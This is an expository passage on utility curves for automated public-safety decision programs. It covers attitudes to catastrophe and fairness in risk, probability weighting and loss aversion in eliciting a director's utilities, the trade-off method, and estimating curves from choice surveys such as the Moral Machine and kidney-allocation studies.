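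The result also did not replicate in 1988, when Keller and Sarin repeated the question and 42 of 53 respondents preferred the independent risks. Keller and Sarin also described an island where 100 people were at risk of a fatal disease and there was too little serum. Sharing it equally would give everyone an independent 10% chance of dying. Giving all of it to the 50 northerners would reduce their chance to 5% and leave the 50 southerners with 15%. Ten people would die on average either way, and 52 of the 53 respondents chose to share the serum equally.

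Rheinberger and Treich count this as catastrophe acceptance, the opposite of catastrophe aversion, because sharing the serum makes the number of deaths more variable. But the difference is tiny, with a standard deviation of 3.00 deaths if the islanders share and 2.96 if they don't. Fairness between north and south is a much more likely reason for the respondents' choices, since their answers about which option was fairer matched those choices almost perfectly.

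Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich tabulate, 13 show catastrophe acceptance, three show aversion and three are mixed. Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995), for instance, asked 222 people about the London Underground. 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. Most of these results conflict with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 statement that the public appears to accept many small accidents more readily than rare severe ones.

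The exceptions suggest that the type of hazard and the respondent's job both matter. Itaoka and colleagues (2006) found catastrophe aversion when they asked about nuclear accidents. Rheinberger (2010) asked about road accidents and estimated an exponent of 0.84, which indicates mild catastrophe acceptance. Hubert and colleagues (1991) found strong aversion among 22 senior French officials, but these officials were responsible for local safety and may have been thinking of more than the deaths.

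All of these choices were hypothetical, and respondents usually didn't have to consider what safety costs. Economists have used real money to test whether people prefer to win and lose together, but the results conflict and are weak evidence of what people prefer when lives are at stake.

### Fairness as a separate attribute

Keeney's theorem applies only to programs that score nothing except the number of deaths. A designer can avoid it by scoring fairness as a separate attribute. *Technical Note—Measuring Equity in Public Risk* (Sarin, 1985) and *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler, 1985) both take this approach and distinguish two kinds of fairness. Ex ante equity is how evenly an option distributes the chances of death, and ex post equity is how evenly the actual outcomes fall.

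For two people, a simple version adds a penalty for unequal risks to a steepening death curve:

expected (deaths²) + g · (p₁ − p₂)²

Here g is the weight on ex ante equity. With independent risks and a fixed total, the first term falls by half of (p₁ − p₂)² as the risks become less equal, so the program chooses balanced risks whenever g is greater than 0.5. Lower scores are better, and if g = 1, two risks of 10% score 0.22 while a single risk of 20% scores 0.24. The program also avoids catastrophes. If a fair coin decides which of two people dies, the score is 1, and if it decides whether both die or neither does, the score is 2. Each person's risk is 50% in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the death curve.

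Some preferences can be represented only by adding a separate attribute to the utility function. *Shared destinies and the measurement of social risk equity* (Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli, 2009) describes a country with two cities of 50 people each. A hurricane might destroy one of the cities, and each has a probability of x/2 of being hit. The government can protect one city completely, or divide its budget and halve the risk to both. Either way, the probability that exactly 50 people die is x/2, so no curve over deaths can favour dividing the budget.

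With the penalty, however, the program's choice can depend on when it calculates the score. Suppose it scores tossing a coin above naming a victim. Once the coin has landed, one person has a 100% risk and the other has none, which is the same inequality that the penalty was meant to prevent. If the program recalculates at that point, tossing the coin again will score higher than acting on the result. Keeney and Winkler treat ex ante equity as a property of the whole decision strategy. A program built on their approach would have to score the strategy once, at the start, and then keep to it.

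Economists and philosophers have also approached the problem with social welfare functions, which combine individuals' utilities into one score for society. In a well-known example by the economist Peter Diamond, a coin is tossed and two people face one of three cases. In the first, the coin decides whether both die or both live. In the second, it decides which of them dies. In the third, the same person dies however the coin lands. The expected number of deaths is one in each case. The table applies five of the functions that Rheinberger and Treich discuss, with a utility of 1 for life and 0 for death. Scores are comparable only within a row, where higher is better.

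| Social welfare function | Both share a fate | Coin picks the victim | Victim fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: add the expected utilities | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ex ante prioritarian: add the square roots of the expected utilities | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Ex post prioritarian: add the square roots of the actual utilities, then take the expectation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fleurbaey's: average the square roots of the actual utilities, square the result, then take the expectation | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
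| Bommier and Zuber's, with a catastrophe parameter of 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

Prioritarian functions give extra weight to people who are worse off. The ex ante version gives a lower score to fixing the victim in advance, but it scores a shared fate and a coin that picks the victim equally, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both. Marc Fleurbaey's function scores shared fates higher, since nobody then ends up worse off than anyone else. The function by Antoine Bommier and Stéphane Zuber scores them lower whenever its parameter is positive. Someone who wants to give both people a fair chance and avoid a double death would rank the coin that picks the victim first, but none of these five functions gives that ranking.

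In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich show that a function can respond to catastrophe only if it is non-separable, meaning that people unaffected by a policy can still change its score. In the speed-limit program, deaths in one district would then affect what the program does in another. Rheinberger and Treich also note that such functions break the Pareto principle, the rule that society should prefer an option if everyone prefers it.

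Limiting the outcomes to life and death eases some of these conflicts. Fishburn (1984), in *Equity Axioms for Public Risks*, examined six fairness conditions for a two-person society and identified which can hold together. Bovens and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Evaluating Life or Death Prospects*, found more ways to respect ex ante and ex post aims at once than exist when utilities can take any value.

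A score with separate terms for individual risks and the number of deaths may still miss whether people die alone or with others. Gajdos and colleagues imagine a factory with five workers in which every shift has a one-in-eight chance of an accident that kills everyone present. Two rotas give each worker the same total risk and each possible number of deaths the same probability. But under one rota a single worker has a one-in-four chance of dying alone, while under the other two workers each have a one-in-eight chance of dying alone. Gajdos and colleagues argue that a society might care about this difference, so they propose a third measure, based on how many people each person would die with. Fishburn and Straffin (1989), in *Equity Considerations in Public Risks Evaluation*, preferred to compare the possible sets of victims directly instead of adding up separate attributes. With this approach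 a designer doesn't have to choose the attributes in advance, but the number of sets doubles with every person added.

### Insensitivity to large numbers of lives

People may also flatten the curve because they cannot grasp large numbers of deaths. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) called this psychophysical numbing and applied Weber's law of perception to the saving of lives. Rheinberger and Treich report that people in the study were largely insensitive to the number of lives an intervention would save when many more lives were at risk. Slovic (2007) argued that large numbers of deaths do not produce a matching emotional response. Västfjäll and colleagues (2015) suggested that thinking about the people one cannot save makes helping feel less worthwhile, so the value of saving one more life might even become negative.

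Olivola and Sagara (2009) proposed that people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they remember. Most deadly events people hear about kill few people, so a toll that rises from 10 to 20 passes many remembered tolls, while one that rises from 1,010 to 1,020 passes hardly any. To test this, Olivola and Sagara showed people different sets of death tolls before asking them to choose between ways of saving lives. People's choices changed with the tolls they had just seen, which would be surprising if each person had a fixed curve.

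The wording of a question can even reverse the curve's bend. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs for fighting a disease expected to kill 600 people. One program would lead to exactly 400 deaths, and the other had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. When the options mentioned only deaths, 78% of respondents chose the gamble. When they mentioned only lives saved, 72% chose the certain result. The outcomes were identical under both wordings, but the first set of choices fits a harm curve that flattens as deaths increase, while the second fits one that steepens.

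Presenting both descriptions together removes much of this effect. Druckman (2001) found that 22.8% of participants chose the certain result when he mentioned only deaths, 68.1% when he mentioned only lives saved, and 43% when he gave both numbers for each option. One might expect a nearly even split from people with straight curves, but it could also come from a population divided between the other two shapes.

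Numbing can't explain every preference for large accidents over small ones. The Underground question gave the same death toll for both alternatives, so respondents did not have to judge how much worse one toll was than another. When Rheinberger asked his respondents afterwards for their reasons, they said they held the authorities responsible for a series of small accidents but saw a rare large one as bad luck.

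### Copying the human curve or correcting it

If a designer copies a flattening curve from human choices, the program may accept more deaths than it has to. With Rheinberger's exponent of 0.84, a crash that kills six people has a disutility of 4.5. A program that scored each crash separately would accept that crash to prevent five others that each kill one person. His questions covered one to six deaths a year, so applying the same exponent to disasters would be a guess. If the exponent did apply, the program would choose a disaster that killed 100 people over 48 separate deaths. Few of Rheinberger's respondents would probably approve of that choice once they saw the numbers.

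Copying also requires choosing whose curve to copy, and under what conditions. The French officials and the Underground respondents disagree about which way the curve bends. Among similar people, the direction also changes depending on whether a question about a disease mentions deaths or survivors. A program trained on answers to one wording would reproduce that wording's effects in every decision it made.

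Linnerooth-Bayer gives the best case for leaving the public's preferences about risk alone. She argues that nobody requires shoppers to judge toothpaste or cars consistently before respecting their choices, so it is odd to require it for risk. Decisions about risk affect lives, but so does almost all public spending, because the money could have gone towards extending lives instead, and governments still pay for other things. Experts who want to correct the public have biases too. And people often consider more than the number of deaths, including whether the danger is voluntary, who controls it and who benefits from it.

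She also cites research by Paul Schoemaker, who found that many people keep violating expected utility theory even after someone points out the violation. An inconsistency that survives explanation may reflect something the theory leaves out. She thinks people dislike disasters partly because a single event decides everyone's fate and nobody can influence it. No curve over the number of deaths can represent this dislike, because the dislike depends on how the deaths come about.

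These are good reasons to respect what people care about, but not to copy the bend. A designer can give fairness, control, grief and accountability their own attributes and weights, so that people can debate them openly. If the designer leaves them in the death curve, the program will apply them in the wrong cases. For example, a flattening curve meant to capture fairness also favours a one-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone over an independent one-in-1,000 risk to each person, although both options treat everyone equally.

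A straight line is therefore the best starting point for deaths. Designers should add terms for the other concerns, and make the curve steeper only at the scale where losing more people would damage society's ability to recover. This would apply to Sunstein's 200 million deaths but not to a city's road accidents. The public should still have a say in the weights, but before relying on people's answers, designers should show them each option in terms of both deaths and survivors, and the total number of deaths their preferred curve would allow.

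## Eliciting one person's curve

A straight line is a defensible default for deaths, but time saved has no obvious default, so someone has to judge how quickly the value of each further hour falls. Decision analysts use the term "elicitation" for working out such a curve from a person's answers. Suppose the person is the city's transport director. The analyst first fixes the range, here 0 to 100,000 hours, and assigns utilities of 0 and 1 to its ends. The analyst then picks a type of question, uses the director's answers to place a few points between the ends, checks them against further answers, and joins them up or fits a formula to them.

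The range should cover everything the program will score, and it must be wide enough to show a bend. Wakker and Deneffe (1996) point out in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* that utility is almost linear over short ranges, so they asked people in their twenties about gambles that covered a large part of their remaining lives.

| Method | Question for the director | Answers needed for three points between the ends |
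|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalent | What certain saving is as good as an even chance of 100 or nothing? | 3 |
| Probability equivalent | What chance of 100, with nothing otherwise, is as good as a certain 25? | 3 |
| Midpoint without risk | What saving divides the improvement from 0 to 100 into two equally valuable steps? | 3 |
| Trade-off | If a plan saves less in one event, how much more must it save in the other to make up for it? | 4 |

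Most people find it easier to choose between two options than to name an exact figure. The analyst can ask the director to choose between the gamble and a guaranteed 60 thousand hours, then repeat the question with 10 thousand and 40 thousand, gradually narrowing down the amount at which the director's choice switches.

### Certainty equivalents

If the director finds a certain 25 thousand hours exactly as good as an even chance of 100 thousand or nothing, then 25 has a utility of 0.5. For a power curve, (25/100)^α = 0.5, so α is 0.5. More generally, if x is the certainty equivalent of a chance p of 100,

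α = ln p / ln(x/100)

One answer is enough if the analyst has chosen a power curve. To get more points, the analyst can ask about an even chance of 0 or 25, which gives the amount with a utility of 0.25, and an even chance of 25 or 100, which gives the amount with a utility of 0.75. If α is 0.5, the answers will be 6.25 and 56.25. This method is called bisection, and an error in the first answer carries over into the next two. The analyst can avoid that problem by keeping the prizes at 0 and 100 and varying the probability.

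The method assumes that the director treats a stated probability of 0.5 as 0.5. Tversky and Kahneman proposed this formula for the weight that people actually give to a probability p:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Their median estimate of γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, which gives an even chance of a gain a weight of about 0.42. A director with a straight utility curve would then answer 42 instead of 50, and the analyst would wrongly infer an α of about 0.80. That error changes the decision in the earlier example with three options, equal weights and a straight injury curve, where the program chooses option A when α is 1 but option B, by 0.374 to 0.369, when α is 0.80.

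The size of the error depends on the probability in the question. The table shows what the same director, whose true α is 1, would answer at five probabilities.

| Stated chance of 100 | Certainty equivalent | Inferred α |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.6 | 1.37 |
| 1 in 3 | 33.6 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 42.1 | 0.80 |
| 2 in 3 | 51.3 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 71.2 | 0.31 |

An exponent that falls as the stated probability rises is therefore a warning sign, which analysts can check for by asking about at least two probabilities. The error almost vanishes at one in three, close to the point where, according to Prelec's *The Probability Weighting Function*, people switch from overweighting probabilities to underweighting them. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2005), in *Reconciling Introspective Utility with Revealed Preference*, found the same pattern in an experiment with money. Certainty equivalents for a one-in-three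 chance of the better prize agreed with the trade-off method, but those for a two-in-three chance differed significantly until the researchers corrected for weighting. One in three is a better choice than the usual even chance, though it is right only on average and may not suit a particular director.

### Probability equivalents

In this method, the analyst fixes the certain amount and varies the odds. If the person considers a certain 25 thousand hours as good as a 50% chance of 100 thousand, the utility of 25 thousand is 0.5, with no further calculation. Abbas (2010) defines utility as this probability in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*. The method, which medical researchers call the standard gamble, suits them because the certain outcome can be something without a natural numerical measure, such as life with a disability, and because an error in one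 answer doesn't affect the others.

When people answer with a probability, their answers tend to be too high, which makes the curve look more concave than it is. In *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* (1985), Hershey and Schoemaker asked people for either a certainty equivalent or a probability equivalent, and later asked the same people for the matching equivalent of the other kind. The probability questions gave systematically higher utilities. Wakker and Deneffe suggest that having to answer with a probability makes people pay more attention to probabilities, and so become more wary of the gamble.

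Loss aversion adds to the problem. With 25 thousand hours on offer for certain, the director may come to regard them as already saved, so the gamble seems to risk a loss. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, give the utility that a stated probability p implies for such a person:

u = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ · w⁻(1 − p))

The weights w⁺ and w⁻ apply to gains and losses, and λ is how much more a loss matters than an equal gain. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, including λ = 2.25, a stated probability of 0.80 corresponds to a utility of only 0.51. Researchers disagree about the right value of λ. Some claim that loss aversion disappears when little is at stake, but Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, reply that those researchers' measure of loss aversion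 may pick up other effects, including probability weighting.

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, applied corrections of this kind and removed the gap between probability and certainty equivalents in their experiment. They recommend the corrections when the analyst can't resolve the inconsistencies directly with the person.

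Another remedy is to make both options gambles. The analyst could ask what chance of 100 thousand hours is as good as a 35% chance of 25 thousand, with nothing otherwise in either case. If the answer is 17.5%, the utility of 25 thousand hours is 0.175/0.35, or 0.5. In the 2005 study, 65 economics students in Murcia valued two health states by five methods, over five sessions at least a week apart. Their answers violated expected utility when one option was certain, but the researchers found no violations when both were gambles.

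### Midpoints without risk

The analyst can also avoid gambles and ask the director for the saving x at which going from 0 to x is as great an improvement as going from x to 100. If the director says 25, a saving of 25 has a utility of 0.5. Asking the same question about the ranges 0 to 25 and 25 to 100 might give savings of 6 and 56, which have utilities of 0.25 and 0.75. The analyst can then check the answers by asking for the saving halfway in value between 6 and 56, which should be 25.

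These answers measure strength of preference without any attitude to risk, so probability weighting can't affect them. Many economists distrust them because no observed choice can verify them. A director who is tired or unsure can also default to 50, which is the same answer a straight curve would produce.

Wakker and Deneffe have a similar objection to direct scaling, in which a person rates each outcome from 0 to 100. Even someone who obeys expected utility perfectly has no reason to give ratings that work as utilities in gambles.

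Abdellaoui and his co-authors compared people's judgements of strength of preference with utilities from the trade-off method and found no systematic difference. If that holds for hours and injuries as well as money, an analyst can mostly ask the simpler questions about strength of preference and use a few gambles as a check.

### The trade-off method

Wakker and Deneffe designed their method so that the analyst doesn't need to know how the person treats probabilities. Suppose a new tunnel may open on time or late. The current speed-limit plan will save 10,000 hours if the tunnel opens on time and 4,000 if it opens late. An alternative plan will save 1,000 hours if the tunnel opens late. The analyst asks the person how many hours the alternative must save if the tunnel opens on time for the two plans to be equally good.

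Say the director answers 20.6. The analyst now changes the current plan's 10 to 20.6, leaves the 4 and the 1 alone, and asks again. This time the director says 35.1. Let s be the weight that the director gives to the tunnel opening on time. The two answers mean that

s · u(20.6) + (1 − s) · u(1) = s · u(10) + (1 − s) · u(4)

s · u(35.1) + (1 − s) · u(1) = s · u(20.6) + (1 − s) · u(4)

Moving the terms for the late tunnel to one side gives

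s · [u(20.6) − u(10)] = (1 − s) · [u(4) − u(1)] = s · [u(35.1) − u(20.6)]

Dividing by s leaves u(20.6) − u(10) = u(35.1) − u(20.6). The step from 10 to 20.6 is worth as much as the step from 20.6 to 35.1, whatever s is. Further questions add steps of the same value, ending at 53.4, 75.4 and 101.3.

These are the answers of a director with a square-root curve who gives an even chance a weight of 0.42. With the same curve and no weighting, the director would have said 17.3, 26.6, 38.0, 51.3 and so on. In both cases the square roots of the answers rise by equal amounts, so an analyst would find an α of 0.5. The event doesn't need a numerical probability. Wakker and Deneffe note that the analyst can say it will "probably" happen, as long as the person gives the word the same weight in every question.

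That condition matters because in modern versions of prospect theory the weight of an event depends on whether it brings the better or the worse outcome. The two reference amounts (1 and 4 here) must therefore both lie below the whole sequence or both lie above it, and the sequence must not mix gains with losses. This is why the example starts at 10. To start at zero, the analyst would need reference amounts above 100. *Source-dependence of utility and loss aversion*, by Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues, later extended the method to cover gains and losses together.

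But errors can accumulate, because each answer becomes part of the next question. If the errors are independent and equally large, Wakker and Deneffe expect the ninth value to be three times as uncertain as the first, because uncertainty grows with the square root of the number of errors. On a concave curve, an early error also grows. If the director's first answer is 22.6 instead of 20.6 and the later ones are faultless, the fourth value is 79.2 instead of 75.4, so an error of 2 has grown to 3.8.

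The questions are also harder to understand, at least at first. Of the 81 people in Wakker and Deneffe's experiments, 16 took a shortcut by adding the same amount every time, which produces a straight line. But 20 used a similar shortcut with certainty equivalents, calculating the average.

### How far the methods disagree

Wakker and Deneffe compared three of the methods on the same people. In one experiment, 54 students and medical residents imagined that they had one of two diseases and chose between two operations. The number of years they would live depended on both the disease and the operation. After the researchers dropped people with missing, contradictory or impossible answers, 41 remained.

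Starting from 6 years, the average trade-off answers were 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years, so 17.0 years was halfway in utility between 6 and 31.5. The halfway point from certainty equivalents was 15.2 years. Twenty people also gave probability equivalents for their own first three trade-off values. These should have been 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, but they averaged 0.535, 0.698 and 0.875.

A second experiment used investments whose returns depended on an election, and retained 36 of its 42 participants. The table gives the exponents that fit each method's average middle answer, after rescaling the range from 0 to 1. These exponents are rough because averages hide differences between people.

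| Outcome | Trade-off | Certainty equivalent | Probability equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Money | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The standard gamble, used alone, makes people's utility for years of life look much more curved than their utility for money, while the trade-off method gives nearly the same curve for both. Wakker and Deneffe attribute the extra curvature in the gamble results to stronger departures from expected utility when lives are at stake. A designer who built those departures into the utility curve would make a program too cautious.

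The standard correction for probability equivalents doesn't fully solve this because it overcorrects. It changes the average middle answer from 0.698 to 0.42 for years of life and from 0.563 to 0.33 for money, when both should be 0.5. Presumably these people distorted probabilities less or minded losses less than the published averages imply. For a single director, the better plan is to rely on trade-off or midpoint questions and use a few certainty equivalents at a probability of one in three as a check.

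### Questions about harm

For injuries, the analyst asks how many certain injuries would be as bad as an even chance of 100 or none. An answer of 71 means a β of 2, as in the earlier examples. Probability weighting also lowers this answer. With the estimates for losses, an even chance has a weight of about 0.45, so a director with a straight harm curve answers 45 and the analyst infers a β of 0.88. Probability weighting therefore makes a person look risk-averse about time saved but risk-seeking about injuries.

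Trade-off questions also work for harm, with the signs reversed. The alternative plan injures fewer people if the tunnel is late, and the director says how many more injuries would be tolerable if it opens on time. Abdellaoui (2000) used the method for money in *Parameter-Free Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions* and found concave utility for gains and convex utility for losses, as prospect theory predicts, without having to assume a formula for either curve.

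Wording can reverse the curve's bend, as it did in the disease problem with 600 lives, so the analyst should describe every plan in a sequence the same way, for example by the number of people hurt. The analyst can then repeat a few questions in terms of people spared. If the curve bends the other way, the director should decide which answers to keep.

Some people refuse to trade at all. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker left two such participants out of the published data from their 2001 experiment. Recording a refusal as an ordinary answer can produce nonsense. For example, someone who won't accept any risk of death to cure a disability would have a probability equivalent of 1, which gives life with the disability the same utility as full health. The analyst should ask why the person refuses. A director who finds the question offensive may answer a different question. But if the director would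 not accept one more injury for any amount of time, a weighted sum can't represent that preference.

### Time trade-offs and person trade-offs

Injuries also differ in severity, so the program needs to measure a broken leg and a spinal injury on one scale. Health economists often use the time trade-off. They ask a person how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with the condition. If the answer is eight, they give the condition a value of 0.8, where full health is 1 and death is 0.

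That calculation assumes that each year of life is worth as much as the next. If the utility of years follows a square root, the same answer implies a value of √0.8, or 0.89. The question involves no risk, so probability weighting has no effect. However, reluctance to give up years of life makes every condition look milder. For conditions that people consider worse than death, the interviewer can add healthy years before the years with the condition. If two healthy years are as good as five healthy years followed by ten with the condition, then 2 = 5 + 10v, and the value v is −0.3.

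In the person trade-off, the analyst asks about other people, which is closer to the program's task. The analyst asks the director how many broken legs a city would have to prevent for that to be as good as preventing 100 deaths. If the director says 5,000, a broken leg counts as 0.02 of a death, provided both harm curves are straight. If both curves have an exponent of 0.5, it counts as √0.02, or about 0.14. The analyst can't tell which is correct by asking again with 10 deaths, because the answer would be 500 in both cases. The analyst needs the shape of the harm curves from another source before using this ratio.

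Answers to a person trade-off may also reflect ideas of fairness. Some people will say no number of broken legs can outweigh a death, and others will say everyone has an equal claim to help, whatever their condition. Each method takes one answer per condition, and neither shows how the disutility of an injury changes as more people suffer it.

### Checking the answers

The simplest test of a person's answers is whether they ever give a lower utility to more of a good thing. Five of the 54 people in Wakker and Deneffe's life-years experiment failed this test. Repeating an early question at the end of the session also helps, because the difference between the two answers shows how precise the other answers are likely to be.

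Trade-off sequences allow a sharper test. In the tunnel example, the analyst keeps the values 10 and 20.6 but lowers the alternative's saving with a late tunnel from 1 to 0, then asks how much the current plan would have to save with a late tunnel for the two plans to be equally good. A director with a square-root curve would answer 1. With 0 and 1 as the new reference amounts, the plans should still be equally good when 20.6 and 35.1 replace 10 and 20.6, and likewise for every later step in the sequence. If they aren't, either the director made a mistake or expected utility doesn't describe these preferences.

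An analyst building a program should ask the director to resolve such inconsistencies, though a psychologist might keep them as data. Wakker and Deneffe cite research in which clients found elicitation more acceptable when the analyst pointed out their inconsistencies and encouraged them to revise their answers.

### Joining the points or fitting a formula

Joining the measured points with straight lines assumes nothing about the curve's family, and it can show a bend that changes direction partway. But it puts corners in the curve, where the slope and therefore the trade-off rate jump. Suppose a director with a square-root curve gives perfect answers at 6.25, 25 and 56.25 thousand hours. With equal weights and a straight injury curve, the program will require 750 more hours per extra injury just below 25 thousand hours and 1,250 just above it, while the smooth curve gives 1,000 at that point.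 The program is also exactly risk-neutral between neighboring measured points, whatever the director feels about risk.

Fitting a formula removes the corners and averages out some of the error, but a few answers can rarely identify the right formula. Suppose a director's answers assign utilities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 to savings of 8, 25 and 50 thousand hours. A power curve with α = 0.5 gives 0.28, 0.50 and 0.71 for these savings, and an exponential curve through the middle point gives 0.19, 0.50 and 0.77. The two curves fit about equally well. But at a saving of 1 thousand hours the power curve is almost twice as steep, so the program would require about half as much extra time saved for each further injury. An analyst who expects decisions about savings this small needs to ask the director about them directly.

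Wakker and Deneffe describe a test that can separate the two families. If a trade-off sequence is still equally spaced in utility after the analyst multiplies every amount by the same number, the curve is a power or a logarithm. For example, under a power curve, doubling 10, 20.6 and 35.1 to 20, 41.2 and 70.2 should give another pair of equally valuable steps. If the sequence is still equally spaced after the analyst adds the same number to every amount, the curve is exponential or straight. People may fail both tests. In a 2011 study, the psychologist Kris Kirby used gambles he had designed so that each family made exact predictions, and neither family fitted people's answers.

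The analyst should therefore plot the joined points first and fit a formula only if its curve stays within the error found by repeating questions. The analyst should also leave one or two answers out of the fit and check whether the formula predicts them. If no formula passes both checks, a smooth curve that goes through the points and never falls is safer than a familiar formula that misses them, as long as the program uses the curve only within the range the director's answers cover.

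## Estimating curves for a population from survey choices

To estimate curves for a population, an analyst usually runs a survey of short questions, because thousands of residents can't each spend an afternoon discussing a tunnel as the transport director can. Each question describes two options, such as two sets of speed limits with their forecasts, and the respondent chooses the better one. The analyst then finds the curves that make these answers most likely.

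### From choices to a curve

People don't always choose the option they value more, and they slip most often when the two are close. The usual way to allow for this is a logit model, which gives the probability that a person chooses option 1 over option 2 as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−s · (U₁ − U₂)))

U is the score from the earlier sections, w_b · u(b) − w_h · d(h), and s is the person's sensitivity. If s is zero, the person chooses at random, and if s is very large, the person nearly always picks the option with the higher score. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of all the answers and searches for the weights and curves that maximize the product. Doubling s has the same effect as doubling both weights, so the analyst can estimate only s · w_b and s · w_h from the survey, but their ratio is enough to compare time with injuries.

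Some questions reveal much more about curves than others. For example, two respondents might both have weights of 0.4 on time and 0.6 on injuries and a sensitivity of 20, but the first has straight curves and the second has α = 0.5 and β = 2. In the earlier choice between 64 thousand hours with 36 injuries and 36 thousand hours with 16, the first picks the fast option 46% of the time and the second 59%, so it would take many answers to tell them apart. If the survey instead offers 25 thousand hours with 30 injuries, against no time saved and no injuries, the first accepts the injuries 17% of the time and the second 95%.

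The analyst also has to decide what kinds of curve the model allows:

| Terms in the model | Estimates for time saved | Sign that the curve is concave | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | a weight and the exponent α | α is below 1 | bends the same way everywhere |
| Quadratic | coefficients on b and b² | the coefficient on b² is negative | can turn downwards |
| Piecewise linear | a slope between each pair of neighbouring levels | the slopes fall | has more numbers to estimate |

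Quadratic terms are popular because any logistic regression program can fit them if b² is added as a column of data. They are risky outside the range of the survey. For example, a quadratic that matches the square-root curve at 0, 50 and 100 thousand hours peaks at 110 thousand, and beyond that, saving more time would lower the estimated utility.

### Why a survey needs at least three levels

If every option in a survey saves either 20 or 80 thousand hours, the time curve affects the answers only through the number w_b · (u(80) − u(20)). This number is 0.24 for both a straight curve with a weight of 0.4 and a square-root curve with a weight of 0.537. The two curves therefore predict the same answer to every question, and adding respondents can't separate them. They differ between the two levels, where an increase from 20 to 50 thousand hours gives 50% of the utility gain from 20 to 80 on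 the straight curve and 58% on the square-root curve.

The analyst needs at least three levels to detect a bend in the curve, because three levels give two steps to compare. An S-shape takes at least four levels to detect. As with one person's answers, a few points aren't enough to identify which family the curve belongs to.

Surveys measure curvature more precisely when they ask about levels that are far apart. With a square-root curve, the steps from 20 to 50 and from 50 to 80 differ in utility by 0.07, while the steps from 0 to 50 and from 50 to 100 differ by 0.41. If two surveys measure the utility of each level equally well, one using levels 20, 50 and 80 needs about 33 times as many answers as one using 0, 50 and 100 to measure the curvature with the same relative precision.

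### What surveys in machine ethics could have detected

The Moral Machine, the best-known survey in machine ethics, is a website that shows a self-driving car with failed brakes and asks which of two groups the car should spare. By October 2017 it had collected over 30 million answers from more than 3 million people. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) fitted a logit model to samples of these answers. The model described each outcome by 18 features, such as how many of those spared were old or doctors, and gave each feature a weight.

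Their hierarchical model gives each respondent personal weights but assumes that these cluster around the average of a group, such as a country, so it can estimate one person's weights partly from other people's answers. In their test, it learned from eight answers per person and predicted the next five. Its accuracy, which they report only in a graph, improved as the sample grew from 4 respondents to 128, while the accuracy of a version that treated each respondent separately did not.

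Respondents also took longer over dilemmas where the model's prediction was close to 50%, which supports the logit's assumption that a small difference in score makes a choice harder. But the score is linear in the counts, so saving four doctors is worth twice as much as saving two. The model therefore could not have captured any curvature, although the data might contain some because the groups vary in size.

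Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) took a more flexible approach in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*. They surveyed 89 people at a Dutch university, mostly students, and dropped two who failed attention checks. Each participant answered 24 questions, choosing between two actions an automated vehicle could take in a dilemma or rejecting both. The actions differed in six attributes, including physical harm, legality and environmental harm, with four levels each. In cross-validation, which tests a model on answers held back from the fitting, their model correctly predicted 63.8% of choices. Participants rarely rejected both actions, so guessing between the two would score close to 50%.

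This model has a separate coefficient for each level, so it can show uneven steps between levels. When little physical harm was at stake, a minor breach of the law lowered a scenario's utility by 0.58, a moderate breach by 0.65 and a severe one by 0.99. Most of the drop comes between no breach and a minor one. Whether the curve bends depends on how far apart the levels are in seriousness. If a designer placed no breach, minor, moderate and severe at 0, 1, 1.1 and 1.7, the same coefficients would form a straight line.

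The survey's design makes it impossible to estimate curvature for physical harm. No question mixed the two milder levels, no harm and minor injury, with the two graver ones, serious injury and death. Gros and colleagues fitted a separate model to each pair, so each model covered only two levels of harm. They connected the models with a fixed rule that the vehicle always chooses an outcome from the milder pair over one from the graver pair. The rule came from a pilot study with ten people, and the main survey never tested it. It also makes the trade-off rate between the pairs infinite, since nothing else can outweigh the difference. The levels also describe how badly someone is hurt, so they can't show whether a second injury matters less than the first.

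The format of a survey question can matter as much as the attribute levels it uses. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) found in *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles* that people who watched animated dilemmas gave more priority to physical damage than people who saw drawings.

### Noisy answers and overfitting

Surveys about kidney transplants give better data on the shape of utility curves because they ask each person far more questions. Respondents see two patients and decide who should get the one available kidney. Each profile lists five features, such as the years of life the patient would gain and the years already spent waiting. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, analysed 77 people who each answered about 480 of these questions. About 23% of the questions were exact repeats, and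 respondents changed their answer on 6.9% of those. No model of a person can therefore predict more than about 93.1% of the repeated answers.

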